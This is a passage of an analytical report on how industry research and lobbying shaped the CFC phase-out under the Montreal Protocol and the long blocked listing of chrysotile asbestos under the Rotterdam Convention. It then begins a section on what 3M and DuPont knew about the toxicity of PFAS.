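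The demand for a measured loss of ozone before regulation is harder to defend, because CFCs last so long in the atmosphere. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010) quotes the policy scholar Edward Parson, who explains that even if all emissions had stopped at once, the loss would have roughly doubled over one or two decades. Recovery would then have taken another 50 to 100 years. Instruments were also inadequate. In its report of early 1984, the academy still called for equipment that could measure ozone to within a few per cent at an altitude of 40 kilometres, where models predicted the greatest proportional change. Regulators who waited for a clear measurement would have faced further losses they could no longer prevent.

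The makers' assurance that there was time to wait also needed evidence. DuPont reasoned that depletion would be gradual and that world production had stayed below its 1974 peak through 1983. That argument was fair while production stayed down, but by the mid-1980s growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than offset the fall in aerosol use.

### Why controls stalled between 1980 and 1986

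The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978, only four years after the hypothesis appeared. Consumers had already begun to avoid the sprays, and the makers' calls for delay achieved little.

In 1980, after the academy raised its forecast, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending controls to other uses. DuPont helped organise makers and users into the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which opposed the plan. According to the American Institute of Physics, Kevin Fay of the alliance later testified that its members had believed in 1980 that rigorous analysis "would eventually disprove" the theory. Fay had an interest in saying so, but the academy's forecasts did fall soon after 1980.

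Maxwell and Briscoe attribute the lapse of the EPA's plan to the lower forecasts, fading public interest and a Reagan administration that disliked regulation. They think the industry hardly needed its lobby by then. Governments abroad had producers to protect. Britain, for example, resisted controls, and its main CFC maker, ICI, was its largest industrial firm. Manufactured doubt about ozone therefore probably explains little of the delay in these years.

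Doubt about substitutes may have mattered more than doubt about the science. *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (Grist, 2011) describes a 1979 report in which DuPont acknowledged possible alternatives but said they would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and need ten years of research. Most readers took this to mean that replacement was uncertain. When the threat of regulation receded, DuPont and the other makers stopped their research. In 1986 DuPont estimated that alternatives could be on sale in volume in about five years, given the right incentives. The two estimates could both have been honest, since the second assumed that governments would create a market. But governments depended on the makers for such estimates, and *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) notes that governments never seriously considered searching for substitutes themselves.

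### Why DuPont changed its position

British scientists discovered a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The following June, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled what would happen if CFC production kept growing, and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy and then DuPont called for an international limit on CFCs. The Montreal Protocol, agreed the following year, froze production and consumption and required countries to halve both by the end of the century. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. Within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

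DuPont has always said that it followed the science, and told Congress so again in 2007. The timing supports that account for 1988. McFarland had sat on the panel, and the measured losses were larger and earlier than the models had predicted. The account is less convincing for 1986, when nobody yet knew what had caused the hole. DuPont still saw no immediate hazard at current emissions in its statement that September, but it drew a different conclusion from the uncertainty. It had previously wanted to wait because it expected answers soon. Now it thought that answers could take decades, so it considered it "prudent to limit worldwide emissions" in the meantime.

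The prospect of American regulation fits the timing in 1986 better. EPA officials said that only an immediate 85 per cent cut would stop chlorine from accumulating. Steed and Fay believed that strict national rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. DuPont wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. The company preferred a compromise treaty to faster cuts at home.

Early in 1987, opponents of the treaty within the US government, led by Interior Secretary Donald Hodel, tried to "reopen basic questions about the scientific evidence", according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan, Climate Hero* (2024). By then the largest CFC maker supported an international limit, so these officials were more sceptical than the company.

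Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on the market for substitutes. The aerosol ban had left American makers with spare capacity and poor profits. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs and to face fewer competitors, but customers would not pay that much while CFCs were still available. Parson is less sure that profit was the motive, because the new markets carried large risks. Some of those risks materialised. For example, electronics firms found ways to clean circuit boards without buying a substitute from DuPont. European makers also stood to gain in the long run but resisted controls, so the prospect of higher profits alone cannot explain why DuPont moved first.

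DuPont wanted a treaty in particular because it wanted producers abroad to face the same rules. American makers had lost about 20 per cent of the world market because of the aerosol ban, while European firms went on selling CFCs for sprays. DuPont's 1986 statement cited "trade and economic equity questions" as a reason for international action, and its support for the Protocol depended on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage.

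These motives are compatible. The evidence suggests that fear of American rules prompted the first change, that experience of the aerosol ban led DuPont to seek common rules, and that the prospect of selling substitutes made controls acceptable. New measurements then sped up the decision to stop production. Falkner points out that the 1988 findings did not require any particular policy, and DuPont could have defended the 50 per cent cut as a reasonable compromise.

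### How the Protocol tightens its controls

The Montreal Protocol has a fast procedure, called adjustment, for chemicals already on its lists. The parties must review the controls at least every four years, based on scientific, environmental, technical and economic assessments. They can then reduce the permitted production or consumption of a listed chemical, or phase it out sooner. UNEP's *Article 2* requires the treaty's secretariat to circulate a proposal six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties try to reach consensus, but as a last resort two thirds of those present and voting can adopt the proposal. The decision binds every party, normally six months after formal notice, without ratification or a right to opt out.

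At first the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which favoured large consumers. The London Amendment of 1990, published by UNEP, replaced this condition with a requirement for both a majority of developing countries and a majority of the other parties.

Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol is slower than tightening existing controls because it requires an amendment, which binds only the governments that ratify it. Listings under the Stockholm and Rotterdam conventions do not require an amendment. A CFC maker that wanted to slow the tightening of existing controls could not rely on one friendly government to block a decision or opt out of it.

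The parties first used the procedure in London on 29 June 1990, when they replaced the 50 per cent cut with a phase-out of the five CFCs by 2000. The change took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990).

### Industry experts on the assessment panels

Adjustments to the protocol depend on expert panels that advise the parties on atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. Committees under the technology panel assess whether users can replace particular chemicals. Many committee members come from the affected industries, though they are supposed to act as technical experts, not company representatives. In 1989 the organisers excluded CFC producers because they expected obstruction. Parson reports that the producers did not obstruct the work when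 the organisers later admitted them.

The Montreal Protocol's Scientific Assessment Panel also used industry-sponsored research. One chapter of its 1989 report drew heavily on a study of CFC alternatives by more than 50 scientists, and the panel disclosed that fifteen CFC producers had organised and sponsored the study.

The argument that industry participation sped up controls is based on what the panels found feasible. In 1987 neither makers nor users accepted that a complete phase-out was practical. Two years later the technology panel concluded that countries could cut the five CFCs by more than 95 per cent by 2000. In 1991 it reported that nearly all use would probably end sooner, between 1995 and 1997, and in 1992 the parties brought the deadline for most CFCs forward to 1996. Engineers who used the chemicals could show regulators what worked. Electronics manufacturers had called the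 solvent CFC-113 essential, but several then developed other cleaning methods, and world consumption of it fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

Industry's participation in the technology panel may have slowed controls on CFC substitutes. Many makers had invested in hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which also damage ozone, though less than CFCs do. In 1990 governments agreed only to a voluntary end date of 2040, or 2020 if possible. In 1995 the panel judged that ending HCFC use by 2015 was technically feasible but would impose unjustifiable costs on owners of existing equipment. The parties chose 2020 and allowed ten more years of supplies for servicing that equipment. Falkner sees this as a success for industry. But replacing working air conditioners early costs money, and a panel with no industry members might have reached the same view. Makers also lobbied their governments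 directly, so the panel's own effect is hard to isolate.

### Methyl bromide

The dispute over methyl bromide is the strongest evidence for critics of industry participation. Farmers used this gas to kill pests in soil, especially before planting strawberries and tomatoes. The parties added it to the Protocol in 1992. Its makers joined the relevant technical committee but, unlike the large CFC producers, had no substitutes to sell. Gareau reports that manufacturers and many users fought for a finding that no alternatives existed, then attacked the committee's 1994 report when it identified some. In 1995 most members thought users could cut their use by 50 per cent by 2001. Of the minority who disagreed, some thought users could stop entirely and others thought they could cut only a few per cent.

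The committee overcame its deadlock and by 1998 had found alternatives for 95 per cent of uses. In 1997 the parties had set 2005 as the end date for industrialised countries, but they also allowed "critical use" exemptions. Governments and observers expected these to be very small, according to *A Bit of Good News for the Ozone Layer*, an account by the environmental group NRDC.

Exemptions for methyl bromide had a looser test than those for CFCs. An exempt use of CFCs had to be critical for health, safety or the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, the government requesting the exemption decided whether going without the gas would cause a "significant market disruption". American growers applied to their government, which sought the parties' approval. To support the strawberry requests, the United States used an economic assessment that the California Strawberry Commission had helped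 to fund, by researchers at the University of California, Davis. In 2003 the technical committee reported that alternatives were technically and economically viable for all strawberry and tomato production. The parties nevertheless allowed American growers almost 10,000 tonnes for 2005, after the United States had threatened to leave the treaty. By 2009 the United States accounted for more than 90 per cent of exempted use worldwide.

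Later results in California contradicted the growers' forecasts. *Moving away from methyl bromide* (2012) found that strawberry yields and acreage rose as the permitted amounts fell. This does not prove that growers could have stopped using the fumigant in 2005 without loss, since they had several more years to adapt. But the exemptions also gave them less reason to adapt. Julie Guthman, who studies the industry at UC Santa Cruz, found that the exemptions had delayed the development of substitutes.

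Barring the manufacturers from the committee, as some later proposals for chemical panels would do, might have made its early reports clearer. But it would not have stopped the exemptions, because the American government obtained them even after the committee found that growers had alternatives.

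## Chrysotile asbestos in the Rotterdam Convention, 2004 to 2026

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is a fibrous mineral used mainly in cement roofing sheets and water pipes. It is the only kind of asbestos still in large-scale use. In 2006 the governments of the Rotterdam Convention agreed that chrysotile met every criterion for listing, but they did not list it at that year's Conference of the Parties or at any of the next nine. Listing requires consensus, so a handful of governments could block it each time. Many of them said the science was uncertain. By then, chrysotile producers had been funding research on its dangers for decades.

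### Research that producers paid for

In 1966 J. Corbett McDonald, an epidemiologist at McGill University, began a study of about 11,000 men who had worked in Quebec's chrysotile industry. The Quebec Asbestos Mining Association, which represented their employers, gave about $1 million for the research in its first six years. McDonald's team estimated each man's exposure from his job history and old dust measurements. They followed the men for decades and compared death rates at different levels of exposure.

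By the end of 1992, about 8,000 of the men had died, 38 of them probably from mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen that is very rare without exposure to asbestos. Men with the heaviest exposure also had more lung cancer. But mesothelioma was less common than among miners of other kinds of asbestos, and McDonald's team attributed most of the cases to tremolite, another asbestos mineral that contaminates some Quebec ore. Producers could therefore cite the study as evidence that chrysotile itself was dangerous only in very dusty conditions.

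McGill reviewed the research in 2012, after a television documentary criticised its funding, and found no misconduct. Critics complained that the university had investigated itself. Even if the data were sound, a sponsor can benefit from the choice of which workers to study. John Dement and colleagues, then at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, studied a South Carolina textile mill that used mostly chrysotile, much of it from Quebec. Lung cancer there rose far more steeply with exposure than it had among the miners. Scientists still disagree about why, though one possibility is that the textile workers breathed in longer fibres. A regulator who relied only on the studies of miners would have underestimated the danger to some people further down the supply chain.

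Industry later funded research on how long chrysotile stays in the lung. David Bernstein, a toxicologist in Geneva, had rats breathe in fibres for five days, then counted how many remained in their lungs over the following months. Half of the longest chrysotile fibres disappeared within several hours to about eleven days, depending on the mine they came from. For long fibres of amphibole asbestos, the group that includes tremolite, this took more than a year. Bernstein argued that fibres that clear so fast have little chance to cause disease at low exposures.

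The measurements may be accurate, but the conclusion depends on further assumptions. Workers breathe in fibres for years, so new ones replace those that clear. Chrysotile fibres also split and break, and some of the fragments reach the lining of the lung, where mesothelioma begins. Clearance tests do not measure cancer incidence, and rats that inhaled chrysotile in longer experiments had developed tumours.

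Georgia-Pacific, an American building products firm, funded some of the clearance research while fighting lawsuits over a plaster-like joint compound it had sold that contained chrysotile. From 2005 it paid for a series of studies, some of them by Bernstein, and its own lawyers took part in discussions of the manuscripts. In 2013 a New York appeals court ordered the company to give a judge its internal communications about the studies, partly because the published papers had not fully disclosed the lawyers' role. The company wanted to defend itself in court, not to influence a treaty, but chrysotile producers could use the results for both purposes.

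### The case for controlled use

The International Chrysotile Association, which lobbies for producers, accepts that asbestos has killed many people but attributes most of those deaths to amphiboles and to working conditions that no longer exist. In *Chrysotile on Ice* (Renner, 2007), Clément Godbout, president of the Chrysotile Institute, a Canadian body with government funding, also blamed amphiboles and past practices such as spraying asbestos mixtures onto walls as insulation. He argued that modern products lock chrysotile into dense cement, so factories can keep the amount in the air very low, and that chrysotile cement gives poorer countries affordable water pipes.

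The association adds that some substitute fibres have had less testing. It also points out that the International Labour Organization (ILO) permits controlled use of chrysotile in its 1986 asbestos convention. In 2006, however, the ILO resolved that the convention should not be read as endorsing continued use.

Part of this case has good support. In 2000 John Hodgson and Andrew Darnton of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, a government regulator, compared cohorts of workers exposed to different kinds of asbestos. They estimated that, for the same exposure, the amphiboles amosite and crocidolite carried about 100 and 500 times chrysotile's risk of mesothelioma, respectively. The gap for lung cancer was much smaller. A less potent carcinogen can still kill many people if enough of them are exposed to it, and chrysotile accounts for most of the asbestos ever used.

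The claim about controlled use is the weaker part of the case. A factory can enclose its machines, but it cannot stop a builder from cutting a roofing sheet with a power saw or a labourer from breaking up the roof thirty years later. Renner reports that many groups consider controlled use a fallacy, particularly in developing countries. Even if controlled use were possible, that would be a reason to list chrysotile, so that importing governments could decide whether they could manage the hazard.

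### What cancer researchers have found

IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, has classified all forms of asbestos as carcinogenic to humans since 1987. An expert group it convened in 2009 confirmed that this includes chrysotile and concluded that asbestos causes mesothelioma and cancers of the lung, larynx and ovary. Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous substances* reports that the World Health Organization believes countries should ban chrysotile.

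The remaining question was how large the risk is among people exposed almost entirely to chrysotile. IARC and a Russian state institute studied this in the town of Asbest, which has the world's largest active chrysotile mine. Joachim Schüz and colleagues published the main results in the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute* in 2024. They followed 30,445 miners and mill workers to the end of 2015, by which time 11,110 had died. Deaths from lung cancer rose with dust exposure among men, but the pattern was less clear among women. The risk of dying from mesothelioma was about 7.6 times as high for workers in the highest category of fibre exposure as for those with the lowest exposure.

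That last figure rests on only 13 mesothelioma deaths, and its confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 49.5. The study found no link with cancers of the larynx or ovary. Campaigners had criticised IARC for working with an institute whose staff defended continued use of chrysotile. If those ties influenced the study, they would probably have biased it towards finding less harm, which makes the increases in lung cancer and mesothelioma more persuasive.

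### How governments came to agree that the criteria were met

Experts had recommended chrysotile for listing before the treaty took effect. In February 2002 an interim committee proposed listing chrysotile and four amphibole forms of asbestos. In November 2003 governments accepted the amphibole forms but put off a decision on chrysotile, and in September 2004 they again failed to agree on it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–13 October 2006* (2006). *Hazards* (2006), a British workers' health magazine, named Canada, China, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and India among the countries that blocked the listing in 2004.

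The permanent review committee then started the review again, with notices of national bans or restrictions from Australia, Chile, the European Community and others. It recommended listing chrysotile in February 2005, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *Chrysotile asbestos* page. A year later, the committee agreed by consensus on the guidance document for importing countries, according to IISD. Scientific disagreement therefore did not stop the experts from recommending the listing.

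When the COP met in Geneva in October 2006, its president, Yue Ruisheng, first asked delegates whether the committee had followed the treaty's procedures and whether chrysotile met the criteria. Kyrgyzstan, with Russia's support, objected that the committee should not have relied on notices that governments had already considered under the interim procedure. The UN Environment Programme's legal office had advised that the earlier failure to agree did not invalidate those notices. After a long debate, the delegates accepted that the committee had followed due process.

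They could not agree on the second question, whether to list chrysotile. Canada called the COP "a body for policy decisions" and opposed listing "at this time", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 10 October 2006* (2006). Ukraine, Kyrgyzstan, Iran, Peru, India and Russia supported Canada and called for solid scientific evidence of the risks. Some of them wanted to wait for the full report of a World Health Organization workshop on asbestos fibres and their substitutes, since delegates had received only a summary. Ukraine and Iran also wanted more information on substitutes and said the known ones were more hazardous.

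New Zealand suggested listing chrysotile immediately but delaying the listing's effect until governments had dealt with these concerns. This would have been a sensible compromise for governments that sincerely wanted more time, but the parties still did not agree. The final decision recorded that chrysotile met the criteria, put it on the next COP's agenda and encouraged governments to share information about it in the meantime. The EU, the African Group and several other countries said political pressure had prevented the listing.

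Canada's distinction had some legal basis, since the final decision belongs to the COP. But the demand for more science came too late, because the criteria concern the risk evaluations behind national bans. The objectors had agreed that chrysotile met the criteria, so they had already accepted that at least some of those evaluations were adequate. They had not necessarily conceded that chrysotile was too dangerous to use. A government could consistently hold that Australia had good reasons for its ban and that controlled use was safe elsewhere.

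### The governments that objected

The group of objectors changed considerably between 2006 and 2025. The table lists the meetings that have a fairly full record of who objected.

| COP | Governments reported as opposing the listing | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Canada, India, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Peru, Russia, Ukraine | Renner |
| 2015 | Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Zimbabwe | Larson |
| 2017 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Syria, Zimbabwe | Chemistry World |
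| 2023 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Zimbabwe | Earth Negotiations Bulletin |
| 2025 | Belarus, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Russia | Earth Negotiations Bulletin |

Larson (2015), in *Russia helps block export restriction on asbestos*, reported that the 2015 list of objecting governments came from groups at the meeting who spoke to Agence France-Presse. The list may omit governments that objected less openly. The Wire Science counted India among seven opponents in 2022.

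Canada, which exported most of the chrysotile it mined and used little itself, led the opposition in the early years. At the 2008 COP its delegates said little in public but encouraged other governments to object, according to *Canada Again Serves as Roadblock at Rotterdam Convention on Asbestos* by IndustriALL, an international union federation that campaigns against asbestos. IndustriALL cites a Canadian government memo as proof that Canada's motives were economic and political, and that scientific doubt played little part.

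Other official papers, released under Canada's access-to-information law, support that account. They show that in 2006 Paul Glover, a senior official at Health Canada, told colleagues that the department would prefer to list chrysotile. He reasoned that telling importers about the hazard was consistent with controlled use. The government opposed the listing anyway. Internal documents like these are usually how manufactured doubt is revealed, but these concern a government rather than a company, and they show officials disagreeing with their government's policy rather than privately admitting that its scientific claims were false.

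In June 2011 Canada openly opposed the listing, while India temporarily dropped its objection. Delegates who favoured listing signed a declaration complaining that a small number of governments had blocked it at three COPs in a row. According to the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *Declaration on Chrysotile Asbestos* (2011), the reasons those governments gave "were not relevant to the criteria of the convention".

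Fifteen months later, in September 2012, the federal industry minister, Christian Paradis, announced that Canada would stop opposing the listing. By then Canada no longer had a chrysotile industry to protect. Its last mines had stopped work, and Quebec's newly elected government had promised to cancel a loan that would have reopened one of them. Paradis said it would be illogical to oppose the listing when Quebec, the only province that produced chrysotile, was going to prohibit mining it. Canada banned asbestos in 2018 and spoke in favour of listing at the 2023 COP.

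The change did not end the deadlock, because Russia had joined the treaty in 2011 and could now block a listing itself. The International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *Rotterdam Convention 2013* (2013), a campaigner's diary of the next COP, describes a veto led by Russia. Hindry recalls in *A Pyrrhic victory for the Russian asbestos industry* that Russia supported listing each of four pesticides at the 2015 meeting on the grounds that it did not make, use or import them. This suggests that Russia based its position on its own trade. The pattern is less clear later, since Russia also opposed listing chlorpyrifos, mercury and methyl bromide in 2025.

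Iran, Peru and Ukraine, also former objectors, supported the listing in 2023. But a single remaining objector could still block it. If Canada had dropped its opposition before 2012, chrysotile might still not have been listed, and the same applies to Kazakhstan today.

### The spy among the campaigners

Producers' allies also tried to learn what their opponents were planning. From 2012 to 2016 Rob Moore, a British television producer, presented himself to anti-asbestos campaigners as a sympathetic film-maker. He was working for K2 Intelligence, a corporate investigations firm that paid him more than £460,000 in fees and expenses. He won the trust of Laurie Kazan-Allen, who ran the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, and passed information about the campaign to K2.

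Kazan-Allen and other campaigners sued. K2 had to name its clients, who had links to Kazakhstan's asbestos industry, and in 2018 the campaigners won substantial damages in a settlement. The episode shows how much somebody was willing to pay for information about the campaign. There is no sign that the information changed a COP decision, since Kazakhstan could object there without knowing its opponents' plans.

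### Attempts to change the rules

The COP has never settled its general voting rule. The disputed wording would let governments decide matters by majority when consensus fails, and in 2006 President Yue said that the COP would act only by consensus until governments agreed on it. Canada and Colombia supported adopting the wording in 2023, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023), but governments deferred the issue to the next COP and postponed it again there. Adopting the wording would not have allowed a majority to list chrysotile, because the treaty itself requires consensus for a listing in Annex III.

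A group of African countries therefore proposed in 2017 to amend the treaty so that the COP could list a chemical by a three-quarters vote, as under the Stockholm Convention, if every effort to reach consensus had failed. The COP did not adopt the proposal, and some governments objected that countries would be less willing to cooperate over chemicals listed against their wishes.

In 2019 governments adopted a system for dealing with parties that break the rules. They had failed for years to agree on one, but the treaty allowed them to add it as a new annex by vote, and it passed by 120 votes to 6. Supporters of listing chrysotile tried to do the same in 2023 with their proposed annex for blocked chemicals, which would have allowed listings by a three-quarters vote.

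Fourteen parties sponsored the proposal. A group of UN experts supported it and said that a handful of countries had persistently blocked listings, according to Counterview (2023). Opponents argued that two parallel lists would confuse customs officers and other officials, weaken Annex III and harm developing countries. The sponsors replied that developing countries would benefit because more chemicals would require importers' consent.

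The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 9 May 2023* (2023) records that China, India, Argentina, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Iran wanted to keep listing decisions by consensus, as did the Indian Chemical Council, a trade association. The United States, an observer, supported listing all the proposed chemicals but cautioned against setting a troubling precedent (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2023).

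Nigeria nevertheless called for a vote on the last day. Russia appealed twice against holding one, and delegates had to decide each appeal by secret ballot, which took several hours. Both appeals failed. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Be Aware of Toxic Chemicals in Everyday Life* (2023) reports that 92 of the 132 parties voting, or about 70 per cent, voted for the amendment. That was seven votes short of the 99 needed for a three-quarters majority.

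The result shows that many more governments defend the consensus rule than defend chrysotile. Only six governments had spoken against listing chrysotile that week, but 40 parties did not support the amendment. Argentina and Iran favoured listing chrysotile but still spoke against voting. Argentina went on to oppose listing several pesticides in 2025, including the weedkillers acetochlor and paraquat. A farming country that wants to keep its power to block the listing of a weedkiller has a reason to protect the rule that keeps chrysotile off the list, even if it has no interest in asbestos. The ballot was secret, so nobody can say how many of the 40 reasoned this way.

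The new annex might have done little to control trade in chrysotile. Russia and Kazakhstan, the two largest producers, could have declined to ratify it, and their exporters would then have had no new duty to obtain consent. Importing governments would still have received official guidance on the hazard, and the industry could no longer have said that the treaty's members had never listed chrysotile. According to the Rotterdam Convention's *Proposed amendments* page, no proposal for a new annex is now under consideration.

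Opponents of the listing have tried to change the procedure in the other direction. According to IndustriALL (2017), Russia asked the COP in 2017 to remove chrysotile from the list of candidates. Russia made the same request in 2023. In 2025 Kazakhstan proposed a general rule under which any item still unresolved after three ordinary meetings would leave the agenda. It said this would save money and avoid repeated reviews of outdated evidence, and that a government could reintroduce a chemical through the normal procedure with newer data.

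The proposal would have rewarded governments for holding out. If the rule had applied from the start, chrysotile would have come off the agenda in 2011. Carbosulfan, which was listed only at the fifth attempt, would have come off it before its opponents changed their minds. Supporters would then have had to start again with new national notices while the objectors waited.

Colombia, the EU, Japan, South Africa and many others opposed the proposal, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 6 May 2025* (2025). Several suggested the reverse, a vote on any chemical that the COP had failed to list three times. Kazakhstan later withdrew its proposal, according to the Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025).

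### The May 2025 meeting

Chrysotile came before the COP for the tenth time on 7 May 2025. Allan, Dubrova and colleagues (2025), in *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights*, name 34 parties that spoke in favour, counting the EU as one. Six opposed the listing, and they gave different reasons:

| Government | Evidence of harm missing or insufficient | Importance to the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Yes | |
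| Kazakhstan | Yes | |
| Kyrgyzstan | Yes | Yes |
| India | | Yes |
| Laos | | Yes |
| Belarus | | Yes |

Belarus had just joined the treaty. Zimbabwe, a former producer, asked the COP to wait for new evidence but did not oppose the listing outright. The Chrysotile Association told delegates not to be "carried away by rhetoric" and said there was no evidence of harm from high-density chrysotile products. An alliance of chrysotile workers' unions said its members knew how to use the material safely, and Kazakhstan's employers' confederation stressed jobs in the cement industry. Other unions described deaths from asbestos and argued that workers had a right to know about the danger.

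The COP put chrysotile on the agenda of its next meeting, planned for April 2027. Panama has offered to host it, according to the Council of the European Union (2025). The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Chemical Review Committee (CRC-22)* (2026) lists the eight candidates on the review committee's programme for September 2026, and chrysotile was not among them. The committee finished its work on chrysotile twenty years ago, and only the COP's decision remains.

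### How much of the delay doubt explains

Doubt about the science could have had a formal role in the delay only until 2006, when the COP agreed that chrysotile met the criteria for listing. The interim committee had recommended listing it in 2002, so doubt may account for up to four years of the delay, and several of the governments that raised it had an asbestos industry. Since 2006, no government has needed to dispute the science to block the listing.

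Judging by the reasons given in 2025, India, Laos and Belarus would still have objected on economic grounds even if Russia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan had all accepted that chrysotile was harmful. Any one of the three could have prevented the listing. Stated reasons may not be the real ones. In 2023 the six objectors, including India, had cited a lack of recent research on harm to workers. India's shift to an economic objection in 2025 suggests that its position did not depend on the science.

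The objectors also had a chance to respond to new evidence. In 2023 Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Zimbabwe asked for an assessment of newer data, which went beyond the treaty's criteria, according to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the Triple Conference of the Parties to the Basel* (2023). In 2024 Schüz and colleagues, including Russian investigators, published results from their Asbest study of recent workers at a Russian mine. In 2025 Russia told the COP that there was no evidence that chrysotile was harmful. A government could reasonably have disputed the size of the risk on the basis of 13 deaths from mesothelioma, but not the existence of evidence.

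Economic interests explain more. Renner put the annual trade in chrysotile at $600 million in 2005 and noted that, unlike many listed chemicals, it was still economically important. Governments listed the amphibole forms of asbestos without similar trouble, but the comparison is imperfect because amphiboles are more dangerous, which left less to argue about. Canada is a better test because it changed its position when its mines closed, although the scientific case against chrysotile had been strong for decades.

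Economic interests can delay a listing even when the science is not the main issue. Countries that use pesticides such as acetochlor have blocked their listing because they fear higher costs for farmers, a lack of alternatives and private certification schemes that penalise listed chemicals. Some of these fears may be exaggerated. A delegate at the 2025 COP cited a study that found no conclusive evidence that listing affected pesticide prices or international trade in pesticides, according to a draft report of the meeting (Rotterdam Convention, 2025). But a government can object without proving that listing would harm its economy.

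Those interests would not have been enough to block the listing without the consensus rule. Under a three-quarters vote, the 34 parties that spoke for listing chrysotile in 2025 would easily have defeated six opponents and Zimbabwe, unless many of the silent parties had joined the minority. The objectors could still have used chrysotile at home after a listing. The consensus rule and the trade interests of the few governments that used it therefore explain most of the delay since 2006, and manufactured doubt explains much less of it.

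Doubt may still have mattered indirectly. A government that believes in controlled use will think a listing has drawbacks and no benefits, so producers' research may have helped create some of the interests that governments now defend. The research also gives delegates a more respectable reason to object than protecting their country's mines. These effects are plausible, but none of the meeting records shows that a government would have agreed to the listing without the industry's studies.

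At the 2025 COP, the Swiss aid organisation Solidar Suisse and several unions said that the chrysotile lobby cites the mineral's absence from the treaty's list as evidence that people can use it safely, and as a reason to avoid health warnings on its products. A buyer who does not know about the consensus rule could easily believe the safety claim, because the list does not show that governments agreed in 2006 that chrysotile belonged on it.

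## PFAS in the Stockholm Convention, 2005 to 2026

Between 2009 and 2025, governments added four groups of PFAS to the Stockholm Convention's lists. Each listing took four or five years from nomination, whereas chrysotile has gone two decades without a decision under the Rotterdam Convention. But 3M and DuPont, the main American manufacturers, had evidence from the 1960s onwards that some PFAS were toxic, and they published little of it. Any delay they caused may therefore have happened before the first nomination, when no committee was reviewing PFAS.

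### What PFAS are

Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) are synthetic chemicals built on carbon chains in which fluorine replaces some or all of the hydrogen. They resist heat and repel oil and water, so companies have used them since the 1940s in non-stick pans, stain-resistant fabrics, food packaging and firefighting foam. American regulators had counted 12,034 variants by 2021.

PFAS persist because the bond between carbon and fluorine takes a lot of energy to break. According to GreenFacts, which summarises scientific reports for general readers, fully fluorinated acids do not degrade in the environment. Some other PFAS, called precursors, partly degrade and leave one of these acids behind. Global Issues' *Highly persistent toxic waste threatens 'many, if not all, human rights'* (2026) describes a recent United Nations report which concluded that PFAS can remain in the environment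 for centuries and that nobody can yet remove them from contaminated ecosystems.

The four listings cover closely related chemicals. 3M made PFOS, which went into fabric treatments and firefighting foam. DuPont bought PFOA, which company documents call C8, from 3M and used it as a processing aid in making Teflon. PFHxS is a relative of PFOS with a shorter carbon chain, and the long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids (long-chain PFCAs) are relatives of PFOA with longer carbon chains.

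### What 3M and DuPont knew

*The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) is the most systematic account of what the companies knew. Bero also measured the funding effect in tobacco research. The paper analyses 39 internal documents, dating from 1961 to 2006, that the lawyer Robert Bilott obtained while suing DuPont. The documents are now in an archive at the University of California, San Francisco, that grew out of the 1998 tobacco settlement.

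The researchers read every document and checked it against six tactics that earlier studies had found in tobacco and other industries:

- steering the research question
- funding and publishing favourable research
- suppressing unfavourable research
- distorting public discussion
- setting scientific standards to suit the company
- taking favourable findings directly to decision makers

A document could count under more than one tactic. To establish what the public could have known, the researchers also searched a medical database for papers on PFAS toxicity from 1940 to 2002. They found 595, only 66 of them published before 1980.

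The companies' own toxicologists had found harm early. In 1961 Dorothy Hood, DuPont's chief of toxicology, reported that chemicals used to make Teflon enlarged rats' livers at low doses, and advised staff to handle them "with extreme care". A 1970 memo described PFOA as highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when swallowed. In a 1979 study, two dogs died two days after a single dose of PFOA's ammonium salt. By 1990 DuPont's laboratory had linked PFOA to testicular tumours in rats.

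DuPont also had warning signs from its workers. In 1978 a company physician, Y. L. Power, found raised liver enzymes, a possible sign of liver damage, nearly four times as often among employees who worked near Teflon as among a comparison group. DuPont had two laboratories re-evaluate the tests. Their results showed the same trends, but the laboratories defined the normal range differently, and DuPont used the more permissive definition. It then reported internally that there was "no conclusive evidence" of a health problem.

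In 1980 the companies surveyed workers about their pregnancies. Of eight pregnancies at DuPont, two had produced babies with eye defects, and a third baby had PFAS in its umbilical cord blood. Research at 3M had linked PFOA to eye changes in rat fetuses. DuPont moved women away from the chemical and presented this as a precaution. In April 1981 it told employees that it knew of "no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8 [PFOA] at DuPont".

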